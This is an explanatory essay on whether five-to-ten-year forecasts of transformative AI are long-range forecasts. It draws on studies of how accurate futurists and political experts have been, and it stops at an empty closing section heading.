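# Are claims that transformative AI is five to ten years away long-range forecasts?

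## What is a long-range forecast, and what is being claimed about AI?

Some developers of advanced artificial intelligence and some professional AI forecasters expect AI to transform the economy and society within five to ten years. Many people discount these claims because forecasts of technology decades ahead have a poor or unknown track record. Defenders reply that a prediction about 2031 does not look decades ahead, and that we will soon know whether it was right.

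"Transformative AI" here means AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did.

1. Forecasts made decades ahead are unreliable, or nobody knows how reliable they are.
2. Claims that transformative AI will arrive within five to ten years are forecasts of that kind.
3. So those claims deserve little weight.

Someone can accept the first premise and still reject the argument by denying the second. They can argue that a claim about the next five years extends trends researchers are already measuring, and that the five years will end while people still remember who made the claim. If they are right, there is one less reason to discount the claims, but that is not evidence that the claims are true.

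Whether the second premise is true depends on what "of that kind" means. If it means "made decades ahead", the premise is false, since five to ten years is at most one decade. A sceptic probably means, more loosely, "too far ahead for anyone to forecast well". On that reading the premise might be true, but the failure of thirty-year forecasts does not establish it. The sceptic needs evidence that forecasts are already inaccurate at five or ten years.

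### How far ahead is "long-range"?

The *range* of a forecast is the time between making it and the date when someone can check it. *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, by the pseudonymous analyst niplav, uses essentially this definition to sort roughly 90,000 predictions from two forecasting websites for hobbyists. Checking a forecast requires *resolution*, which means that someone settles it as true or false by criteria the forecaster stated in advance. Many forecasters also give a *median date*, by which they think the event is as likely as not to have happened. A person whose median date is 2030 can still think there is a fair chance that the event won't happen before 2045.

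No definition of long-range forecasting is generally accepted, according to the EA Forum's *Long-range forecasting* entry. The most cited threshold is ten years. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019), a review for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, used it, and niplav followed, putting forecasts of one to ten years in a middle category. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who ran the best-known study of expert political prediction, used a much shorter threshold. His "short-term" forecasts reached one or two years ahead and his "long-term" ones usually three to five.

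Tetlock's label depended a good deal on which forecasts had come due when he published in 2005. According to Muehlhauser, Tetlock had asked his experts about periods of up to 25 years, but by then only a few of the ten-year forecasts had come due, and none of the 25-year ones. Nothing in that history suggests that forecasting becomes a different kind of task after the third year, and nobody has shown that it does at the tenth.

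Whether the second premise is true still depends on the choice of threshold. A claim made in December 2026 about 2033 has a range of about seven years, so it is not long-range by the ten-year threshold but is clearly long-term by Tetlock's usage. A sceptic and a defender could each cite a respectable source for their label without getting any closer to agreeing on how much to trust the claim.

A forecast's range is measured from the date it is made, so forecasts of the same event by the same year can have very different ranges. The inventor Ray Kurzweil first predicted human-level computer intelligence by 2029 in books published in 1999 and 2005, according to the publisher's note in his *The Singularity is Nearer*. That was a thirty-year forecast in 1999, but someone who predicts the same date now is making a three-year forecast.

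Kurzweil reached the date by plotting how much computing a fixed sum of money buys. He told Science Friday that he thought roughly a trillion calculations per second would match a human being, and that he expected the line on his chart to reach that level in 2029. He also said that events were right on track. If AI reaches human level in 2029, his 1999 forecast will deserve far more credit than one made this month, because he had much less to go on.

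A shorter range helps only a forecaster who uses the extra information. Someone who says "2029" in 2026 can see what current AI systems do and how fast they have improved. If they have looked at that evidence and would have changed the date had it pointed elsewhere, they have made a new forecast. If they repeat the date out of loyalty to an old chart, they are still relying on 27-year-old reasoning, even though the date is only three years away.

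### Who expects what

Most of the prominent forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), broadly meaning AI that matches people across the full range of intellectual work. Definitions vary so much that a forecast of AGI means little until the forecaster defines the term. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said that he personally thought "we're there". By their usage, a forecast of AGI by 2028 has already come true, but AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that neither man named a definition or a test.

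A forecast that names a test can still be ambiguous. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark that places an AI agent in unfamiliar environments without instructions and leaves it to work out the goal. According to the AGI Society, Astra scored 62.7% on it with the organisers' standard software and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved the model's reasoning between requests. If someone had forecast a score of 90% by the end of 2026, whether the forecast was correct would depend on which software they had specified.

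Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has defined AGI more explicitly than most. By "minimal AGI" he means an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. "Full AGI" would cover everything human minds can do, including exceptional feats such as developing a new scientific theory. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* describes his proposed test for whether a system qualifies. The system must first succeed at a broad set of typical human tasks. Teams then spend months looking for weak points, with access to every detail of the system, and it qualifies if they find none.

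In the interview that The Decoder covered, Legg gave minimal AGI a 50% chance by 2028. On November 25, 2026, he put the chance of minimal AGI *before* 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, as Digg reported that month in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. That leaves about thirteen months. The wording matters at such a short range, because some readers will take "by 2028" to include the whole of that year, which nearly doubles the time allowed. Legg's own test also requires months of hostile searching, which a system finished in November 2027 could not get through before the year ends. The forecast might therefore be correct but not resolve until well into 2028.

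Demis Hassabis, who founded DeepMind with Legg and runs it, now expects AGI in two to three years. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, puts that at roughly 2028 or 2029. Hassabis defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has suggested testing for this by training a system only on what people knew up to 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

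Hassabis has been moving his dates closer. A Chinese-language article, 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), reports that in April he thought AGI very likely within five years, and that in June he said three to five years, give or take one. Counted from June, three to five years means mid-2029 to mid-2031. In October he said two to three years, which means late 2028 to late 2029. The four months between those two forecasts explain only a small part of the change, so he has also changed his mind about the date. His earlier forecasts are less clear, because Kanchwala notes that other outlets have quoted him giving longer windows in February.

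The two DeepMind founders, Hassabis and Legg, may disagree about when AGI will arrive, even though their forecasts sound alike. Hassabis's definition of AGI is much closer to Legg's full AGI than to his minimal AGI, and in the interview Legg expected full AGI to come three to six years after minimal AGI. Unless Legg has since shortened that gap, Hassabis's forecast is bolder by several years. It is also harder to score, because Hassabis gave a window with no probability, while Legg gave a probability for a specific date. If 2029 passes without AGI, nobody will know whether Hassabis had been 95% or 55% sure it would arrive by then.

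Forecasts this close are recent, and the meaning of a "short" timeline has changed. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, described the change in "'Long' timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short", an April 2025 essay in her newsletter, *Rising Tide*. The philosopher Toby Ord retells her point in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*. Before ChatGPT, a short timeline meant that advanced AI might come in 10 to 20 years. A long one meant that there was no sign of it coming in the next 30, if it came this century at all. By the time Ord wrote, people with short timelines were talking about five years or less, and many who had previously had long timelines were saying 10 or 20. Over one five-year period, the average forecast on the prediction site Metaculus fell from about 50 years away to about five.

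This history partly explains why the sceptical argument persists. Ten years ago, sceptics used it against claims with a range of 10 to 20 years, which is long-range by any threshold in use. The second premise was true then, so people who learned the objection at that time were applying it correctly. People still use the phrase "short timelines", but the claims it describes now have a different range.

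### Arrival, odds and aftermath

People who say that AI will transform the world soon are often making several claims, and these do not all have the same range. The simplest is that a certain kind of AI will exist by a certain date. The range of that claim is about a year for Legg's minimal AGI and two to three years for Hassabis's AGI.

Many forecasters decline to name a date and spread their probability over many years instead. Ord discusses the example of Daniel Kokotajlo, an author of *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI progress runs very fast. Kokotajlo was forecasting AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The single likeliest year in his forecast was 2028, yet he gave only a 27% chance of success by then. His median date was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. (His group, the AI Futures Project, has since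 moved its dates nearer, in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026.)

Ord divided Kokotajlo's probability among American presidential terms: 28% fell in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that, and 24% later. The third of these terms ends in January 2037. So about three quarters of the probability fell within roughly the next ten years and can be checked fairly soon, and about a quarter was a long-range forecast by the usual threshold.

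Ord's own forecast in Forethought combines a substantial near-range claim with a median more than ten years away. He is forecasting AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong, and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. He sees about a 1 in 5 chance that it arrives within five years, by about 2031. His median date is 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 years to 100. A sceptic who objects to long-range forecasting has grounds to doubt the 2038 figure, but the same objection does not obviously apply to the 1 in 5 chance.

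The sceptics have a much stronger case against claims about what happens after AGI arrives. In June 2026 Hassabis said that AGI would have ten times the impact of the industrial revolution at ten times the speed, a century of change in a decade, according to 澎湃新闻. He expects AGI in two or three years, so the forecast extends to 2038 or 2039, which is long-range by every threshold. The decade begins only once AGI exists, and someone can have excellent evidence about the arrival date but almost none about what follows.

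The definition of transformative AI fits this distinction awkwardly because it refers to effects. A claim that transformative AI will arrive by 2033 has a range of seven years, like any other claim about 2033. But it requires more than a claim that AGI will exist by then, because companies and governments must also have put the technology to use on a huge scale. Evidence that AI systems are improving quickly is directly relevant to the AGI claim but only partly relevant to the claim about transformative AI. The reply to the sceptic therefore works best for forecasts of what AI will be able to do.

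Academic critics have tended to treat all this as one dispute. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) divide the participants into "transformationalists", who expect AGI to alter society profoundly, and "skeptics", who doubt it. Strong transformationalists think this outcome is inevitable, and weak ones think it is probable. Weak skeptics are willing to make long-term technology forecasts but expect slower growth. Strong skeptics think that nobody can make such forecasts meaningfully, or that shorter forecasts deserve priority. Fisher and Severini list the appropriate time frame for technological predictions among the questions that divide the camps.

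Fisher and Severini, though, mostly use "time frame" to mean how much of the *past* a forecaster draws on. Their main example is Kurzweil, who extends his law of accelerating progress back to the Big Bang. An older case is the historian Henry Adams, who started from the doubling rate of coal extraction and in 1909 predicted that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. To believe such forecasts, one has to think that history follows the same pattern over very long periods, and Fisher and Severini are right to call that a heavy burden. They also suggest that the questions dividing the camps may never be fully answerable. That seems fair for a law of cosmic history, but it is much less convincing for Legg's forecast, which comes with a test and a date.

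Even the strongest skeptics of long-range forecasts leave some room for claims about short timelines. The philosopher Margaret Boden objects specifically to long-term thinking about technology. The economist Daron Acemoglu deliberately ended his analysis of AI's impact at ten years and said he was skeptical of looking further. A claim about 2031 falls inside that limit. Acemoglu concluded that the effects of AI over the decade would be small, so he disagrees with people who expect transformation by then about the evidence for those ten years. He could not reject their claim on the grounds that ten years is too far ahead to forecast.

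## What does the record of forecasts made decades ahead show?

The first premise of the sceptical argument can be either that forecasts made decades ahead are unreliable or that nobody knows how reliable they are. Several people have graded old forecasts, with results ranging from 3% right to nearly half right. That spread is a reason to prefer the second version, at least until we know what causes it.

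The lowest figures come from the programmer Dan Luu. In 2022 he took Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, kept those whose predictions were old enough to check, and graded each prediction as written, so a prediction that joined two claims with "and" failed if either claim was wrong. He excluded statements that something "may" happen, since nothing could prove them wrong. Kurzweil got 4 of 59 predictions right, or 7%. The physicist Michio Kaku got 3% right in the part of his 1997 book *Visions* that Luu read. The business writer Patrick Dixon scored highest, getting 8 of 79 right, or 10%, in the opening chapters of *Futurewise* (1998).

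For contrast, Luu added some people he remembered as good predictors. One was the software engineer Steve Yegge, who made nine predictions in 2004, mostly about the next five to ten years. Luu scored him 4.5 out of 9. Luu admits that choosing people this way biases the comparison, so Yegge's 50% is weak evidence of how well engineers usually predict. His example is more useful for seeing what he did differently.

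Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, commissioned a small firm, Arb Research, to grade the predictions in the nonfiction of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" of mid-century science fiction. He chose them because they had thought about future technology but were not famous for being right about it. Arb collected 475 files, about a third of the three writers' nonfiction, and marked each prediction as unambiguously right, unambiguously wrong, or "ambiguous or near miss". In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky counted only predictions looking at least 30 years ahead and left the ambiguous group out of his percentages. The last column below counts that whole group as wrong.

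| | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Share right, as Karnofsky counts | Share right, if ambiguous counts as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Karnofsky writes that Asimov got about half of his predictions right and Heinlein closer to 35%, both slightly higher than the figures in Karnofsky's own table. He was most impressed by Asimov, who in 1964 predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would use telephone screens to study documents and read books. Asimov also wrongly expected cars to float a foot or two off the ground. Arb's graders rated the difficulty of each prediction by how far it departed from the conventional wisdom of its day. On the difficult ones, Asimov got 10 right and 11 wrong, while Heinlein got 1 right and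 16 wrong.

### Why the graders disagree

Near misses explain only part of the gap between Asimov's and Kurzweil's scores. Counting them all as failures lowers Asimov's score from 44% to 35%, which is still five times Kurzweil's.

Much of the remaining difference comes from what each grader accepted as a prediction. In Arb's spreadsheet, Luu found several questions about computers in professional sport and a statement that something "may well" happen, which was marked unambiguously right. He would have discarded all of these. The two projects also sampled different people: Luu's were futurists who became known for predicting enormous changes, while Karnofsky's were novelists who wrote essays on the side.

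Kurzweil's forecast that "massively parallel neural nets and genetic algorithms" would be in wide use by 2019 shows how much the grading rule matters. Luu marked it wrong because the "and" requires both to be in wide use. That reading is correct, but neural networks were the important half, and a grader who wanted to know whether Kurzweil had foreseen the direction of AI would surely give him some credit. Luu would reply that Kurzweil's clear successes were mostly dull, such as his forecasts that there would be no global economic collapse and that cochlear implants, already spreading in 1999, would continue to spread.

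Even graders who use the same scale can disagree. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had an AI model apply Arb's three grades to predictions in a newspaper article by Asimov. The model agreed with Arb on 7 of the 10 predictions that both had picked out. Its grades had generally been harsher than Arb's until Spicer adjusted the instructions.

None of these graders could say what score an ordinary well-informed person would have got. A forecaster can reach 90% by predicting only safe things, while 40% is very good for predictions nobody else expected. Karnofsky concedes that he has no benchmark and that "fine" is a judgement call.

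Muehlhauser reviewed past forecasting exercises and concluded that they could teach him very little about how accurate long-range forecasts tend to be. One reason was that some forecasts were too vague to check. A 1972 forecast that the air would contain 380 parts per million of carbon dioxide by 2000 can be compared with measurements. But forecasters in 1964 predicted that automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. Muehlhauser asks whether a machine that did well only on IQ tests would count, or one that beat people at chess. The forecasters didn't specify, so nobody can tell whether they were right.

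Muehlhauser also criticised how the exercises were set up. Forecasters rarely stated how confident they were, so a 50% success rate might reflect good judgement or overconfidence. There was usually no plan to check the results, so forecasters had little reason to try hard. As far as he could tell, nobody connected with even the best-known studies ever checked them. The studies also weren't designed to show which methods had helped. He was unsure how far any of this applied to his colleagues, who had trained in calibration (matching the probabilities they state to how often things happen) and were forecasting different kinds of event.

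He did find one famous set of forecasts that someone had graded carefully. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts rate each item on a five-point scale. About 45% of the items received an average rating of "good" or better. "Pervasive business use of computers" was among the best rated, and human hibernation was among the worst.

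The two men had written that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the items. Muehlhauser (2017) rejects the charitable reading that they meant only that most of the items had a decent chance. His reason is a second list in the book, of 25 "less likely" possibilities that Kahn and Wiener called even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. The top of that range is odds of five to one on, or a probability of about 83%, so they must have thought the items on the main list likelier than that. By this reckoning they expected at least 83 successes and got about 45. This is fairly strong evidence that they were overconfident, but weaker evidence that they couldn't forecast, since nobody polled other experts in 1967 and 45% might have been a good score.

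Albright also sorted the forecasts into nine fields. Those on computers and communication were about 80% correct, well ahead of the rest. The economist John Kay offered an explanation in *the future is not what it used to be* (1998). He argued that someone who had projected the historic pace of change from 1966 onward would have expected far more than happened in materials, transport, drugs and ways of living, and too little only in electronics. Forecasts about AI may not share the 80% success rate, even though AI is a branch of computing, because most of Kurzweil's failures were about computers too. Kahn and Wiener had predicted that computers would be everywhere in business, while Kurzweil predicted what they would look like, where people would wear them and what they would replace.

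### One author at ten years and at twenty

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil predicted what both 2009 and 2019 would be like. Because the author, method and date of writing are the same, comparing the two sets of predictions might show how much the extra ten years reduced his accuracy.

In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong (2013) split Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and had nine volunteers grade them on a five-point scale from true to false. Of their grades, 42% were true or weakly true and 46% were false or weakly false. A second group, recruited through a volunteering website, graded more harshly, with 30% true or weakly true and 57% false or weakly false. Kurzweil himself had counted 127 of 147 predictions, or 86%, as correct.

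Armstrong later repeated the exercise with 105 statements about 2019, and 52% of the grades were flatly false. Karnofsky notes that false and weakly false grades together outnumbered true and weakly true ones by almost three to one, compared with a rough balance in the 2009 results. But his 2009 comparison uses only the first group of volunteers. By the second group's grades, false already outnumbered true by nearly two to one at ten years, so the later decline in accuracy was much smaller.

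Luu thinks nobody should add up the grades this way, because volunteers could skip any statements they liked. He prefers to average the grades for each statement. By that measure, the volunteers judged only 3 of the 105 statements for 2019 true, and Luu treats 3% as the better estimate of Kurzweil's accuracy. But by the same measure only 32 statements, or 30%, clearly failed, and the other 70 fell in between. Accepting 3% as the success rate means also accepting 30% as the rate of clear failure, which Luu does not draw attention to.

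Kurzweil probably did do worse at twenty years than at ten, but it's less clear that the distance was the cause. For 2009 he predicted that people would be able to give their computers spoken commands. For 2019 he predicted that household robots would be everywhere and reliable, that carbon nanotubes would have replaced silicon, and that virtual touch would be completely convincing. Someone who believes that change accelerates will make bolder predictions about later dates, so we can't use his record to separate the effect of distance from that of boldness. Muehlhauser commissioned a follow-up study of many forecasters, Mullins's *Retrospective Analysis of Long-term Forecasts*, which found no such decline. It compared forecasts of up to 10 years, 11 to 20 years and more than 20 years, and none of the three groups was more accurate than another. Muehlhauser also found that study hard to learn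 from.

### Which failures would a shorter range prevent?

Some sources of error grow with the length of a forecast, because more unforeseen inventions can intervene. A writer in Scientific American, looking back at Asimov's 1964 predictions, pointed out that even he had not foreseen the internet. For a claim about 2031, inventions of that size have five years to intervene instead of fifty.

Small errors in a growth rate also compound. Suppose a forecaster thinks a quantity doubles every 12 months when it doubles every 15. The forecast will be twice the true value after five years, 16 times the true value after 20 years, and 64 times after 30. Luu counts this among the main hazards of extrapolating exponential growth, and the error is much smaller over a short range.

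The data needed to check a forecast can also disappear. Muehlhauser reports that when researchers checked a 1967 forecast of the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, their two sources disagreed, and one of them counted people aged 15 and over. Agencies are less likely to change what they measure within five years. Vagueness, however, is a problem at any range. A forecast of "high-IQ machines" would have been just as impossible to grade in 1969 as in 2000, and Jensen Huang's announcement this September that AGI had arrived is also too vague to grade, even though it was about the present.

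Most of the faults that Luu found in his futurists have little to do with distance. They are faults of method:

- They applied one big idea, such as Moore's law or environmental collapse, to every subject.
- They assumed that exponential growth would continue without asking what was producing it.
- They rounded the evidence up to fit.
- They understood the subject at the level of cocktail-party conversation.
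- They treated a favoured technology as a cure for everything.
- They did not study their own past mistakes.

Kurzweil's forecast about life expectancy shows several of these at once. In 2001 he wrote that medicine was adding almost half a year to human life every year, and would be adding more than a year within ten years. Luu found that the real figure was about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. Much of the worldwide gain came from poorer countries catching up, which could not go on indefinitely. Since 1950, life expectancy had risen roughly linearly or slightly slower than that. By 2016, 15 years after the original forecast, Kurzweil had moved the date back 18 years, from 2011 to 2029.

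He made a similar mistake about computer chips by fitting a curve to the history of transistor size and extending it. Chip engineers at the time expected that making transistors smaller would soon stop bringing the speed gains it once had. Luu remembers this as standard material in undergraduate courses. A forecaster could have learned it by asking an engineer, but not by studying the curve.

The life-expectancy forecast looked only ten years ahead, and many of the other failed forecasts in these samples covered even less time. In 1998 Dixon saw that phone lines were getting cheaper and predicted that most households in rich countries would have several numbers by 2005. He was roughly right about the price but wrong about how people would respond to it. He also expected that by 2000 scanners in rubbish bins would be reordering groceries. The biologist Paul Ehrlich, whom Luu discusses as a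 pessimist with the same habits, opened his 1968 book *The Population Bomb* by declaring that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s, a forecast that looked two to twelve years ahead.

Part of the bad record that the sceptic cites consists of forecasts made five to ten years ahead by people using bad methods, which is a problem for anyone who defends short timelines by saying that they are not long-range. Luu says that when futurists predicted the relatively near future, their accuracy was generally nowhere near Yegge's 50%. If someone expects AGI in 2031 because a line on a chart has been going up, and they have not asked why, the short range will limit how far the line can mislead them but won't improve their reasoning.

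Forecasters may also be too optimistic about dates, which matters most for short-range claims. *Futurism's Track Record*, an essay based on its author's impressions of old predictions rather than a count, suggests that futurists have been fairly good at judging what will be technically feasible but have expected it too soon. They were also poor at foreseeing social consequences and which inventions would sell. Being ten years early hardly matters in a sketch of the next half-century, but it would make a claim about 2031 wrong. The evidence for a general bias towards early dates is mixed, though, since Mullins found that long-term forecasts were as likely to put an event too late as too early.

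### Do today's AI forecasters make the same mistakes?

An obvious objection is that today's AI forecasters are very different from Dixon and Kaku. Many build the systems they are forecasting. They publish probabilities, and some later grade their own forecasts. Karnofsky made a version of this argument in 2022. He thought the novelists had been guessing off the cuff, whereas AI forecasters could draw on surveys of hundreds of researchers and on reports that Open Philanthropy staff who had practised calibration had spent thousands of hours producing. He argued that even forecasts only as good as Asimov's would be reason enough to take the prospect of transformative AI seriously.

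Luu was unpersuaded, and his main example was one of those reports. It estimated when transformative AI would arrive from the amount of computing power it might need. The estimated probability of transformative AI by 2100 depended heavily on how much cheaper computing would become, ranging from 34% with no improvement to 88% with unlimited free computing. But the person who estimated future prices was not a chip specialist. Luu argues that forecasters who attach a probability to a guess of that kind have copied the outward habits of good forecasting without the knowledge that makes them work.

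He has a point about false precision, but the example is weak evidence against short timeline claims. No improvement and unlimited free computing are both unrealistic extremes, and even the first left a one in three chance of transformative AI this century. The report also gave about even odds by 2055, so it was a long-range forecast, and the cost of chips in the 2050s doesn't affect whether AGI arrives by 2031.

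Luu's own findings best support the part of the reply about knowledge of the field. His successful predictors, Yegge and the leaders of Microsoft in the early 1990s, knew their subject in detail and had a great deal of inside information. A senior engineer at an AI company today is in much the same position. But knowledge and inside information don't guarantee accurate predictions. Steve Ballmer had access to information just as good when he said there was "no chance" of the iPhone winning significant market share. Kaku, a working physicist who had interviewed more than 150 scientists, dismissed Kurzweil's predictions as preposterous, but his own scored lower than Kurzweil's.

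Publishing probabilities addresses one of Muehlhauser's complaints. Kahn and Wiener didn't put a probability on each of their 100 innovations, so readers have to infer how likely they thought the innovations were from a remark about even-money bets.

Self-grading is harder to assess. On January 1, 2018, the roboticist Rodney Brooks made dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, with dates running to 2050, and promised to grade himself every year. He published the first appraisal, *Predictions Scorecard, 2019 January 01* (Brooks, 2019), on schedule. That is much better than anything Muehlhauser found in the famous studies. But Kurzweil also graded himself, and gave himself 86%, while outside graders found that less than half of his predictions were correct. Self-grading is more reliable if forecasters set the criteria before they know the answer, and even more so if they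 look for their own misses. After Luu reviewed Yegge's 2004 predictions, Yegge read the discussion, decided that people had been too generous, and gave himself a lower score than Luu had.

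## How quickly does accuracy fall as forecasts reach further ahead?

People who distrust forecasts of five years or more often cite Philip Tetlock's research on political experts. Farnam Street's *the truth is that prediction is hard often impossible* quotes a Foreign Policy article he co-wrote, according to which most experts predicting events five years ahead do "only marginally better than dart-throwing chimps". If forecasts are little better than chance from about five years out, defenders of short timelines can't rely on the fact that five to ten years is much less than thirty.

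The claim goes back to Tetlock's 2005 book, *Expert Political Judgment*, whose results were milder. Tetlock asked experts about matters such as elections, economic growth and defence spending in about 60 countries. In the scores Muehlhauser reprints, the experts' forecasts for the next year or two accounted for about 16% of the variation in outcomes, and their longer-term forecasts, mostly for three to five years, accounted for about 13%. Pure guessing would account for none. The average gap between the probabilities they stated and how often the events happened was about 15 percentage points in the short term and 16 in the longer term. When experts forecast outside their own field, their accuracy fell even less, and by three to five years they did as well as the specialists.

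Accuracy fell only slightly toward chance with range, and the forecasts were already poor at one or two years. Tetlock's book is better evidence that politics is hard to forecast at any range than that forecasting fails after five years.

Tetlock has sometimes put the point more strongly. In *Superforecasting* (2015), he and the journalist Dan Gardner wrote that accuracy approached the level of a dart-throwing chimpanzee three to five years out, in a passage niplav quotes. But in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues deny that Tetlock's 2005 book showed forecasting beyond three or five years to be futile, and write that it "presented no data bearing directly on that controversy".

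### Forecasts that came due by 2022

Their paper provides some of the missing data. In 1988 Tetlock asked 13 people how likely certain countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers and prove it with a test explosion within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he asked 34 people the same kind of question, and also asked them about 40 possible border changes and secessions. The last of these forecast periods ended in 2022.

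Each nuclear list had 21 entries, chosen because they might plausibly acquire the bomb. Three countries did what the question described: India and Pakistan in 1998, and North Korea in 2006. Pakistan and North Korea were on both lists, so the researchers counted five changes out of 42, a *base rate* of 12% over 25 years. Nine of the 40 border questions ended in a change, or 23%.

The researchers graded the forecasts mainly by *Brier score*, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. Beating 0.25 is very easy when events are rare, so the researchers added two harder standards. One is an imaginary forecaster who always predicts no change. The other is an imaginary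 forecaster who always gives the true base rate for the period, which no one could have known in advance.

| | Base rate | Always "no change" | Always the base rate | Non-specialists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear, 10 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear, 25 years | 12% | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
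| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

To measure the effect of range, Tetlock and colleagues fitted a straight line to the scores in each subject. Both lines start at about 0.03 for non-specialists. The error grows by 0.002 for each additional year on nuclear questions and by 0.005 on border questions. For a non-specialist forecasting borders, this works out as follows:

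- at 5 years, 0.03 + 5 × 0.005 = 0.055
- at 10 years, 0.03 + 10 × 0.005 = 0.08
- at 25 years, 0.03 + 25 × 0.005 = 0.155

The square roots of these scores give a typical gap between forecast and outcome of about 23 percentage points at five years, 28 at ten and 39 at 25. The gap therefore grew by about five points as the range doubled from five years to ten. On nuclear questions, the gap was 20 points at five years, 22 at ten and 28 at 25.

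Even these slopes probably exaggerate how much forecasters' knowledge faded. A border that has the same small chance of moving every year is more likely to have moved after 25 years than after five. Forecasters who always say no get good Brier scores while the event is rare, but their scores worsen as it becomes more common, even if they understand the situation just as well. Between five and 25 years, this effect alone raised the error of the imaginary forecaster who always knows the base rate by 0.08 in both subjects. The real forecasters' error grew by 0.09 on borders and by less than 0.08 on nuclear questions.

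For short timeline claims, the comparison between five and ten years matters most. On borders, real forecasters had about a third less error than the base-rate forecaster at both five and ten years, and about an eighth less at 25. On nuclear questions, the specialists only tied with a forecast of "no change" at five years but beat it easily at ten. They tied partly because only one country on either list, Pakistan, made its declaration within five years, which left them little chance to do better. The samples are small and the published scores have only two decimal places, so small differences are weak evidence. But the results show no sign of a sudden loss of accuracy after the fifth year.

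### The subject mattered more than the distance

Forecasters don't score better on another measure just because an event is rare. Imagine a government that acts whenever a forecast reaches some threshold, such as 30%. A lower threshold catches more of the real events but produces more false alarms. Plotting the share of real events caught against the share of non-events that trigger false alarms, for every possible threshold, produces a curve. The *area under the curve* is 1 for a forecaster who separates events from non-events perfectly and 0.5 for one who guesses.

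The area is also the chance that a randomly chosen forecast about something that happened gave a higher probability than a randomly chosen forecast about something that didn't, with ties counting as half. It measures only how well forecasters rank the cases, so someone whose probabilities are all far too high can still score 1.

*Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a reply to commentators by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, reports areas under the curve for forecasts five and 25 years ahead. On nuclear proliferation, specialists fell from 0.98 to 0.97 and non-specialists from 0.93 to 0.89. On borders, both groups fell from 0.86 to 0.75, a decline that rising base rates can't explain.

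Specialists' 25-year forecasts about nuclear weapons were more accurate than their five-year forecasts about borders, scoring 0.97 against 0.86. Even non-specialists did better on nuclear weapons 25 years ahead than either group did on borders five years ahead. Judging these forecasts by range alone would have meant trusting the less accurate ones.

One of the commentators, Treisman, attributed the difference to "causal regularity". A country needs a few well-understood things to build a bomb, including the technical means and leaders who want one, and specialists can keep track of them. Borders move for many reasons that depend on local circumstances. Treisman also thought expertise helps most with moderately regular subjects, because anyone can forecast very regular ones and nobody can forecast very irregular ones.

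In 1997, one specialist wrote that India and Pakistan were "on the edge of declaring" and that North Korea was "5 to 10 years away". India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons the following year, and North Korea did so nine years later. Tetlock and colleagues picked this example because it was prescient, so it doesn't show how well the typical specialist reasoned. But on average, specialists gave all three countries a more than 70% chance of declaring within 25 years, while non-specialists gave them little more than 50%.

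These results come from a very small study. The excellent nuclear scores depend on three countries, and only four of the 13 people in the 1988 group were specialists. Forecasters spent about a minute on each country and had to answer in steps of 10%, so a 4% chance became zero, and 65% of answers were zero. The forecasts can also be checked against only one course of history. Specialists gave Iran a 52% chance of declaring within 25 years, slightly more than non-specialists did, and nobody knows how close Iran came to doing so.

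The choice of subjects limits the study even more. The researchers wanted to give forecasters "a sporting chance", so they used only things that change slowly, with a base rate between 5% and 25% over 25 years. They concede that a determined sceptic could attribute the good results to easy questions in a quiet period. The study disproves the claim that nobody can forecast anything in world politics beyond five years, but it cannot show how many other subjects resemble nuclear proliferation.

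### Thousands of shorter forecasts

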